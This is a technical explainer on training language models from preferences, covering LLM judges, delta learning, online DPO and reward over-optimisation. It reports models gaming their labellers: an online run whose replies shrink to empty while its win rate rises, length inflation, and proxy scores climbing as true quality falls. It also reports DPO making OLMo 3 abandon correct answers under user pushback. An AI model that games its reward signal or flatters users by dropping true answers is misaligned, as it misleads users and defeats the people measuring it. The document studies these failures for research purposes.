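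The criteria are also easy to change. A developer who wants shorter or more cautious answers can edit the judge's prompt and relabel the whole dataset, whereas human labellers would need new instructions and more pay. But the labels are sensitive to the prompt's wording, as Rafailov's two GPT-4 prompts showed.

### How often judges agree with people

Zheng's team produced the best-known evidence that an LLM judge can replace people. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. Cui's team did a smaller check with three students and 400 pairs of answers.

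| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, clear preferences only | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| MT-Bench, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Cui's check, ties included | 60% | 56% | 33% |

GPT-4 therefore agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. When Zheng and colleagues showed participants a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the participants found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

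These averages depend heavily on which answers the judge compares. In Zheng's data, agreement on clear preferences ranged from about 70% when the two models were similarly good to nearly 100% when one was much better. Two answers from the same policy are harder to rank than one from GPT-4 and one from Pythia-12B, so labels on them are likely to be less reliable. The results also apply mainly to GPT-4. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that such studies don't establish whether smaller models, which developers can run on their own computers, judge equally well.

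GPT-4 and people can also agree on average but differ widely on particular sets of prompts. Cui and colleagues asked people to check some of GPT-4's verdicts on their PPO model. The model's average win rate was 67% according to GPT-4 and 64% according to people. But GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than people's on one set of prompts and 15 points higher on another. People checked only 266 pairs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

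### Random and consistent errors

If a judge's errors were random, it would be reasonable to train on its preferences when it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a judge's labels match people's choices except that a random 20% of the labels are flipped. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. The labels understate the preference for A, but A still wins most of them, as it would with any flip rate below 50%. In DPO, the reward margin between A and B at which the updates balance falls from about 2.2 to 1.0.

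Taking the majority of several labels reduces random errors. A single label on this pair favours B 26% of the time. The majority of five independent labels favours B about 11% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so about 0.5% of the time.

Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and people prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs. The judge then agrees with people about as often as two people agreed with each other on MT-Bench, but its label is wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Ten times as many pairs would contain ten times as many wrong labels, all pushing the policy towards longer answers. As the policy's answers get longer, extra length is less likely to improve them, so the judge's agreement with people falls below the 80% measured on the original answers.

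DPO can greatly exaggerate a consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, as an experiment by Geng and colleagues shows. They trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold headings and the rejected answer two. Training raised the number of headings the model wrote per answer from about six to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading, although no answer in the data had more than three. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number hardly changed from six. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone reduced it to about four.

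Real judges make errors of this kind. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one by repeating its items in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. GPT-4 did much worse on maths. In 20 trials with ten problems, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, sometimes on problems that it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to six when it was told to solve the problem before grading, and to three when it solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the grading prompt as a reference answer.

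### Was it the preferences or the stronger model?

Zephyr was trained first on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences, so its improvement could have come from the switch to a better model rather than from the comparisons. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* and concluded that it accounted for almost all of the gain.

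The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5. For the two-step method, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and one from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers used these pairs for DPO. For the simpler method, they fine-tuned the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without DPO. GPT-4 also evaluated the results with the same prompt it had used for labelling, which should have favoured DPO.

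Adding DPO after fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than ten points for most base models. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers used for fine-tuning before DPO, DPO added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude as both teacher and judge gave similar results.

Sharma's team illustrated a possible cause with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers were mostly around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One student copied the teacher, and another learned from 500,000 comparisons between its own answers. The comparisons helped, but the second student still did worse than the first because its pairs contained hardly any very good answers. The simulation matches the real experiment only loosely, since one answer in each real pair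 came from the teacher.

The critique also weakens a common argument for preference data, that judging is easier than writing. Judging may be easier for people, but a language model has to read two long answers to compare them, which can take more compute than writing one. Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback, because people who write examples in bulk may have too little incentive to write them well.

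In Zephyr's experiments, fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best answers made the model worse, while DPO made it better. This is only partial evidence that DPO works better than copying GPT-4, because those answers came from 17 models of varying quality. A more basic limitation of copying is that it requires a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

### Tülu 3: preferences, then answers that a program can check

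Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers had already fine-tuned it on strong examples, including some from GPT-4o and some written by people. In Geng's study, DPO on GPT-4o's preferences still raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 57.2 to 63.0, an improvement beyond what fine-tuning had achieved. Its score on competition maths rose from 31% to 43%, and because those problems have known answers, measuring that gain did not depend on a judge's opinion.

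*Tulu 3* (2024) adapts UltraFeedback's data recipe. Four models from a pool answered each prompt, GPT-4o scored the answers on the same four criteria, and the developers formed pairs the way Zephyr's developers did. They replaced the older models in the pool and added pairs in which one answer came from the fine-tuned Tülu model itself, which gave better results than using only other models' answers. GPT-4o still labelled the data before DPO training began.

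The developers also expanded the original UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by combining its four answers per prompt in different ways. This brought no overall improvement and slightly lowered some scores, but adding new prompts helped.

Tülu 3 uses a modified loss, length-normalised DPO, partly to counter the preference for long answers. In ordinary DPO, an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can build up a large total from many small changes. The modified version divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens:

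margin = (β/|y_w|) log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]

Here |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected outputs. If a 400-token answer gains 0.02 per token and a 100-token answer gains 0.05, the totals are 8 and 5, but the averages favour the shorter answer. Averaging removes an advantage that longer answers get from summing over tokens, but it can't correct a label that is wrong because the judge is biased towards long answers.

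The stage after DPO is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each output is correct, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another family of models from the same institute, describes the same sequence. RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers, so it can't replace preference data for tasks such as writing a travel blog post.

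### Delta learning: pairs without a judge

Geng and colleagues then asked whether Tülu's developers had needed GPT-4o. They kept the prompts and the starting model but generated the answers with two small models, the 3-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. They always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one, without having a judge compare the pairs.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | Average on 11 benchmarks |
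|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model only) | 57.2 |
| Original data, with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B chosen over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, with GPT-4o choosing | 62.9 |

The result is surprising because the 3B model's average was 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to improve. The researchers call this delta learning because the policy learns from the difference, or delta, between two answers, even when neither is better than what it can already write. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, so the rule was a reasonable and free way to choose the preferred answer.

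These experiments are also relevant to Sharma's critique. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones improved Tülu more than fine-tuning on a 72B model's answers did. But Tülu had already learned from strong examples, so further fine-tuning may have had little to add. This result and Sharma's can both be right if copying a strong model is the best first step and preference pairs are more useful after it.

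Geng's team proved a version of the idea for a much simpler model, a linear classifier with two labels. This classifier, the student, moves towards the labels of a better teacher and away from those of a worse one. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%, copying either teacher could make the student worse, but the difference between the teachers points, on average, towards the truth. With many dimensions, the teachers' mistakes rarely line up with the student's, so the useful part of that difference usually outweighs the mistakes. The proof covers only a limited amount of training, after which the student also starts to learn the teachers' mistakes.

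The gains grew with the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, but levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing answers from the 72B Qwen model with answers from the 32B or 14B version made Tülu worse. During that training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell. The researchers suspect that DPO was teaching Tülu to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were better than its own.

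### OLMo 3 and the recipes of 2026

The Allen Institute adopted delta learning for its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers combined it with an LLM judge for the seven-billion-parameter chat version. The training data also included 10,000 preference pairs based on longer conversations.

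| Model | Who wrote the answers | Who chose | Pairs | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (2023) | 17 models | GPT-4 | about 64,000 | nothing |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | a pool of models and Tülu itself | GPT-4o | 271,409 | RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B, first half | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | no judge, larger model always chosen | 125,000 | RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B, second half | 23 open models | GPT-4.1 | 125,000 | RLVR |

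In 2026, researchers still use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, retrained OLMo 3 with fine-tuning, one pass of DPO and then GRPO. It set β to 5, 50 times Zephyr's value. Values this large suit length-normalised DPO, where the log-ratios are averaged per token and are therefore much smaller.

UltraFeedback's scoring method is also still in use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has an LLM judge score answers from 1 to 5 on the original four criteria, but tries to reduce the number of labels needed by selecting the most useful pairs first. For comparison, it also trained a model on the original UltraFeedback pairs. That model's largest gain was about seven points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge. Its scores for school maths and truthfulness rose by about four points each, but its score on IFEval, where a program checks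 whether an answer follows instructions, did not improve.

### A bias that no single pair shows

Leaving out the judge doesn't remove consistent errors from the data. Blank's team measured how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They used 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly and 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" and a claim that an expert disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning did not bring the rate back down.

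Most of the increase came from the delta learning pairs. Training on these alone produced a rate of 35%, while the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged caused less than half of the full increase. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the delta pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%.

This happened because one of the two models that wrote the answers, Qwen3-32B, gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the other, Qwen3-0.6B. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. DPO then teaches the policy whatever distinguishes the models, whether or not the developer wanted it. Across 15 further training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the policy's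 rate.

The tendency could not be seen in individual pairs. A user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and the model did not wrongly back down in any of them. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made no difference. More data made the problem worse, and a random sample of 75,000 delta pairs was enough to produce the full effect. These results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters and one kind of test, so larger models may behave differently.

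Blank and colleagues found no such increase in the original Tülu 3, where GPT-4o had chosen among answers from many models. When they retrained it on delta pairs, it gave in more than twice as often. To fix this, they suggest bringing back the judge and having it choose among answers from a large pool of models, so that no single model's tendencies dominate the chosen answers.

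## A judge that labels new outputs during training: online AI feedback

Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were all trained on sets of preference pairs that were complete before DPO began. An LLM judge can also label the policy's newest outputs during training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this method at Google DeepMind in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. People preferred the resulting models to those from offline DPO by a wide margin. However, the experiments changed both the labeller and the timing of the labels, so estimating how much each contributed requires other studies.

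### How a fixed dataset goes out of date

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the outputs a model learns from and the outputs it produces. Offline DPO may start with a mismatch because another model may have written the preference pairs. Rafailov's team reduced this initial gap by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen outputs. But every update changes the policy, so a gap opens again during training. DPO can keep widening the margin between two old summaries long after the policy has stopped writing anything like either.

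Guo and colleagues checked the initial gap with GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. It gave much lower probabilities to texts by Google's PaLM 2-S, including texts that people had rejected, than to its own. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) plots a policy's new outputs beside an offline dataset, and the two appear in separate regions of the plot.

Reward models go out of date too. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original pairs. A general-purpose LLM judge was not trained on those pairs, so it can't go out of date in this way, though it may still misjudge the new outputs.

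### One training step

Each step begins with a prompt from an existing preference dataset, without its answers or labels. The current policy generates two answers, the judge picks the preferred one, and one DPO update trains the policy on that pair. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next step.

To get a label, Guo's team took the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as its next token, repeated this with the answers swapped, and averaged the results. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.625, so A becomes the chosen output even though the judge favoured the other answer when A came second.

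People rarely label new outputs during training because so many labels are needed. With 128 pairs per step, the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 comparisons. At Lambert's minimum of a dollar per comparison, human labels would cost about $256,000.

The update treats each labelled pair as fixed data, and no gradient passes through the judge. The policy's parameters affect the loss by determining how probable the two answers are, and also by influencing which answers the policy writes and therefore which one wins. The second effect is hard to differentiate because sampling a token and picking a winner are discrete choices, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves both the same and occasionally switches them abruptly. Estimating this effect would require the reinforcement learning methods that DPO was designed to avoid, so Guo and colleagues leave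 it out.

As a result, the judge can be any model, even one available only through a paid service. The policy can still learn the judge's biases, because each verdict makes the winning kind of answer more likely in later rounds. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, analysed this process for the related loss IPO, with a trained preference model as the labeller. They proved that training is equivalent to searching for a Nash equilibrium through self-play. At that equilibrium, no other policy's answers would win more than half of the comparisons according to the preference model. The result of training therefore depends on the labeller's preferences, whether or not people share them.

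### The 2024 experiments

The policy was a supervised fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in the PaLM 2 family, and the judge during training was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, using data from Stiennon's project, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The offline runs used the human labels in these datasets.

A separate model, Gemini Pro, judged the outputs during evaluation, to reduce the risk that a policy would score well by exploiting PaLM 2-L. Gemini Pro agreed with human preferences in 69–72% of pairs, depending on the task, about as often as PaLM 2-L did. For the final comparisons, three people independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

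On summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the supervised model dropped sharply at around step 3,500. Online DPO's win rate kept rising and overtook offline DPO's after 4,000 steps. For the human ratings, the team chose the best version of each model, so the offline model that people rated had not yet deteriorated.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Mean quality, online | Mean quality, offline |
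|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The percentages for summaries match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses in 91 comparisons, so the sample may have been small, but a 58 to 7 split is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two other loss functions gave similar results on summaries, with online IPO beating offline IPO by 65% to 4% and online SLiC beating offline SLiC by 71% to 2%.

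The raters also compared four models' summaries side by side. They chose online DPO's summary in 58% of cases, offline DPO's in 7%, RLHF's in 6% and RLAIF's in 3%, with ties in the remaining 26%.

Online DPO wrote much longer answers than the other methods, which could have inflated its scores. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted each model's summaries into six groups by length and compared the models' human scores within each group. Online DPO still scored highest, so length alone can't explain its lead. The check is imperfect because summaries of the same length may come from different posts, and the dialogue tasks weren't checked.

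### Steering the policy through the judge's prompt

Guo's team also tested whether they could change the policy by rewriting the judge's instructions. They trained two more models on the helpfulness task. For one, they told the judge to prefer the shorter answer when two were similar in quality. For the other, they told it to choose the most helpful, honest and shortest answer.

| Judge's instructions | Average length | Human quality score |
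|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |

Changing a few sentences in the judge's instructions cut the average output length by two-thirds, but quality fell to just above the supervised model's 3.19. The milder instruction gave a better compromise, as quality stayed above offline DPO's 3.44.

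The team used the same kind of control to stop an unwanted behaviour. In early runs, the policy learned to write the user's next message after its own answer, such as a line thanking it for its help. The team instructed the judge to treat any such answer as unhelpful, and the behaviour disappeared.

Both cases involve features that a judge can easily recognise. The experiments do not show that an instruction to prefer true answers would work as well, because a judge can follow it only if it can identify the true answers. A developer also has to notice a problem before writing an instruction against it.

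### New labels or a different labeller?

The offline policies learned from people's choices between outputs that were mostly not their own, while the online policies learned from PaLM 2-L's choices between their own newest outputs. Offline DPO on PaLM 2-L's labels would have helped to separate the effect of changing the labeller from the effect of using the policy's own newest outputs, but Guo and colleagues report no such run.

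In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback by changing only the labeller. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on PaLM 2-L's labels for the same datasets, then used each to train a PaLM 2-XS policy with the same reinforcement learning method. People evaluated the resulting policies.

| Human evaluation | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
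|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the supervised model | 71% | 63% | not measured |
| RLHF preferred to the supervised model | 73% | 64% | not measured |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% | not measured |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF / RLHF / supervised | not measured | not measured | 88% / 76% / 64% |

On summaries and helpfulness, PaLM 2-L's labels were about as useful as human labels, so the change of labeller is unlikely to explain most of online DPO's lead on those tasks, though DPO might respond to the labels differently than a reward model does. On harmlessness, the AI labels gave clearly better results, so they may explain part of online DPO's lead on that task.

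Outputs can differ even when win rates are equal. Lee's team noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes contained plausible but invented details, such as an age that the post never mentioned, where RLAIF summaries did not. RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent. However, in a blind check of 70 examples, the differences in accuracy, coverage and coherence were not statistically significant.

In Guo's experiments, training on the policy's newest outputs was not enough without reliable labels for them. Like online DPO, the RLAIF baseline used PaLM 2-L's preferences and trained on new outputs, but raters chose its summaries in only 3% of the four-way comparisons. One difference is that RLAIF scored the new outputs with a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's earlier verdicts, instead of with PaLM 2-L itself. Guo's team tested the effect of this difference by running online DPO with that reward model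 as the labeller. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the resulting policy beat RLAIF but won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct labels.

Part of that gap may come from model size, because Guo and colleagues followed Lee's procedure, which builds the reward model from the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. But Lee's team found a similar effect when PaLM 2-XS was both the judge and the base for the reward model. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on the judge's direct scores for new summaries to one trained with a reward model that had learned from the judge's labels. For direct scoring, the judge rated summaries from 1 to 10 instead of comparing them, which may also have helped.

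Judge quality mattered a great deal. Guo's team repeated online DPO on summaries with smaller judges from the same family. In the table, the agreement figures come from Lee's tests on pairs where people had a strong preference, and the win rates come from Gemini Pro.

| Training judge | Agreement with people | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 62.7% | 36% | 50% |
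| PaLM 2-S | 73.8% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 78.0% | 82% | 87% |

With either of the smaller judges, online DPO did worse than offline DPO on human labels, so labelling new outputs did not make up for a weaker judge. This result may depend on the task and the policy. When Guo and colleagues trained the larger PaLM 2-S on helpfulness, online DPO with even the smallest judge beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons.

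The best evidence for the effect of timing alone comes from an experiment in which Tang's team saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The outputs and labels were the same, but they no longer matched what the policy was generating at each stage. On three of four datasets, this was little better than ordinary offline training, while on the fourth it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm. The pairs therefore need to be roughly up to date, and a larger or more varied set of pairs is usually no substitute. A model simulated the human preferences in these experiments, so the results don't show how much people would notice the difference.

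### When a policy's own outputs help

In its survey of these methods, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that a policy trained online can learn only from what it already produces.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that this limit matters in practice. They used PairRM, a small ranking model, to label both old outputs from UltraFeedback and new outputs from the policy itself. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length.

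| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO on old outputs | After DPO on its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference training | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, which already wrote good answers, gained three times as much from its own outputs as from other models' answers. Zephyr gained more from other models' answers in the first round. After that round, training on its own outputs raised its win rate to 33.3%, while a second round on the other models' answers reached only 23.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy first needs varied examples and later benefits more from high-quality ones. Phi-2's changes are too small to support much on their own, but there is no sign in them that its own outputs helped.

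Updating the pairs repeatedly can bring further gains. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), a study of counselling replies, training over several rounds with new outputs each time worked much better than a single round. Even when a three-billion-parameter Llama model generated its outputs only once, it learned more from them than from an existing dataset. An eight-billion-parameter model only matched its best offline result, but its performance was steadier as training continued.

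Replacing only the rejected outputs does not have the same benefit. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) tested a version of online DPO that paired a fixed, high-quality chosen answer with a new rejected answer from the policy. The results were nearly identical to those of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. New labels also do not easily repair a policy that has already overfitted an old dataset. When *PILAF* (2025) applied standard online DPO to such a policy, it moved rapidly away from the reference model while its reward gains shrank.

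### Gains and losses in recent online training

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Guo's three tasks, with GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluation judge. Online DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO by 11 points on summaries, 8 on helpfulness and 6 on harmlessness. But its helpful answers were more than twice as long as offline DPO's (654 characters against 275), and its harmless answers were less than half as long (45 against 115). The comparison does not show how much of the improvement people would have noticed if the answers had been the same length.

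The same study suggests that pairwise choices may not be the best use of a judge. Each of the ten models tested as judges agreed with people more often when it scored the answers separately than when it chose between them. The difference was largest for GPT-4 on harmlessness, where agreement was 79% with scores and 56% with choices.

A policy can also lose abilities that the labeller does not test. In the online DPO experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, training on general chat requests alone reduced the share of correct answers on the Math500 test from 47% to 35%. The policy also learned to write longer answers because the reward model tended to score them higher. Adding maths problems with known solutions raised the maths score to 57% without lowering the chat win rate.

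*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses in some runs. It mainly tested whether labelling the most informative pairs works better than labelling random pairs, and found that it mostly did not. It also tracked each policy's average score on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, three small models won 69–86% of comparisons with their starting versions, and their average test scores changed by less than half a point. With an old, weak reward model as the labeller, one of the same models won 98% of comparisons, but its average test score fell by five points.

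The worst run used a reward model intended for safety. The policy's average reply shrank from 206 characters to four within 300 steps. From step 500, all 16 replies in the sample were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. In these experiments, the same model labelled the pairs and measured the win rate.

A stronger labeller did not always prevent such losses. On UltraFeedback prompts, policies trained with one of the better open reward models lost nine or ten points on the tests on average, and results varied widely between repeated runs. The GPT-5-family runs used a learning rate one-fifth as high, which may have made them more stable regardless of how well the judges chose.

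## How performance falls when training goes too far: the 2024 over-optimisation experiments

In Guo's experiments, offline DPO's win rate on Reddit summaries dropped sharply partway through training, although people had labelled all its preference pairs. The original DPO paper had left open whether such a drop is the same over-optimisation already seen in RLHF. To find out, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained dozens of models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, building on a 2022 RLHF experiment by Gao and colleagues.

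### A trusted scorer and a flawed copy

Using human judges to trace how quality rises and falls is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many comparisons. Gao's team instead used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better.

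The team then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They used PPO, with no KL penalty, to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to raise a proxy's score. Because the gold model could score any output, the team could track the proxy and gold scores throughout training.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score peaked higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy predicted the gold labels barely better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

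The labeller in this set-up is right by definition, so the curves show only the damage from drift. This happens when a policy moves towards outputs where what it learned from the labels no longer matches the labeller's verdicts. If an LLM judge supplied the labels, its biases could do further damage by making its verdicts differ from what people want.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that a short formula describes the gold score during reinforcement learning:

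R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the results. This fitted β is unrelated to the β that a developer sets in DPO. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger fitted β means the gain wears off sooner.

With illustrative constants of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

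| KL divergence | d | R(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

Most of the gain comes early. Going from a KL divergence of 4 to 7.4 adds only 0.05 to the gain, and beyond about 55 the policy is worse than it was before training. In the experiment, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while the fitted β was smaller for larger proxies. In this example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises it to 1.79.

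The formula also suggests why fresh labels help. Suppose the policy covers a distance of d = 4 in four steps of 1, with a new proxy trained on fresh labels before each step. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is 4 × R(1) = 4, compared with 1.23 for a single proxy. Both assumptions are simplifications, and the formula can't hold for very small steps because its slope at zero is infinite.

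The same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method. Best-of-N sampling needed much less KL divergence than PPO for the same gain, and its results fitted a different formula, d(α − βd). Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

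### The same curve in DPO

In the 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Reddit summaries and then trained it, mostly in a single pass, on about 92,000 pairs of summaries that people had labelled. They tried three losses and seven values of β at each model size, for a total of 63 combinations.

The losses are DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three depend on the margin m between the two outputs' implicit rewards:

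| Loss | Formula | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling however large a pair's margin becomes. SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, so the pair no longer affects training. IPO's loss rises again when the margin exceeds 1, so training then reduces the margin.

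Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO because β loses its effect in DPO when the labels are unanimous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one output wins every time only if its reward is infinitely higher. The best policy then never produces the losing output, whatever the value of β. Many pairs have only one label, so a preference that 80% of people share can look unanimous in the data.

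Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, and the labels always favour the same one. With enough training, DPO brings that output's probability to 100% at any β. The original version of IPO, which has a target margin of 0.5, stops at 62% if β is 1 and at 99% if β is 0.1. RLHF is less exposed to this problem because, in practice, reward models don't fit such extreme differences.

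The 2024 team measured quality by having GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with summaries from the dataset. GPT-4 supplied none of the training labels, so the results are evidence about DPO but not about using an LLM judge to label training data.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Loosely constrained runs, with a small β, mostly did best after about a quarter of the data (about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates in batches of 128) and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing.

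With 256 posts, the margin of error on one win rate is about six percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints could easily be due to chance. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared across losses and model sizes, and again when the team trained a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues with DPO and SLiC.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* offers another view of the decline.

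*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats the fall in performance as overfitting to the training pairs, a different problem from exploiting a reward model. Overfitting may partly explain the fall when a policy trains on the same pairs several times, but it is a poor explanation for a fall that begins a quarter of the way through the first pass, before any pair is repeated.

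Model size made a large difference. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was more resistant. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

This seems to conflict with Gao's finding that a larger policy peaks at about the same KL divergence. But in DPO one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies did better in Gao's experiment too.

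Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula to their results, using win rates in place of gold scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve based on the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve based on d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support the view that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but they don't show that Gao's formula describes this pattern better than other curves.

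### Why the training statistics give no warning

Developers normally monitor the loss, or how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen output above the rejected one (ranking accuracy). In the 2024 experiments, neither measure predicted the win rate well. With IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

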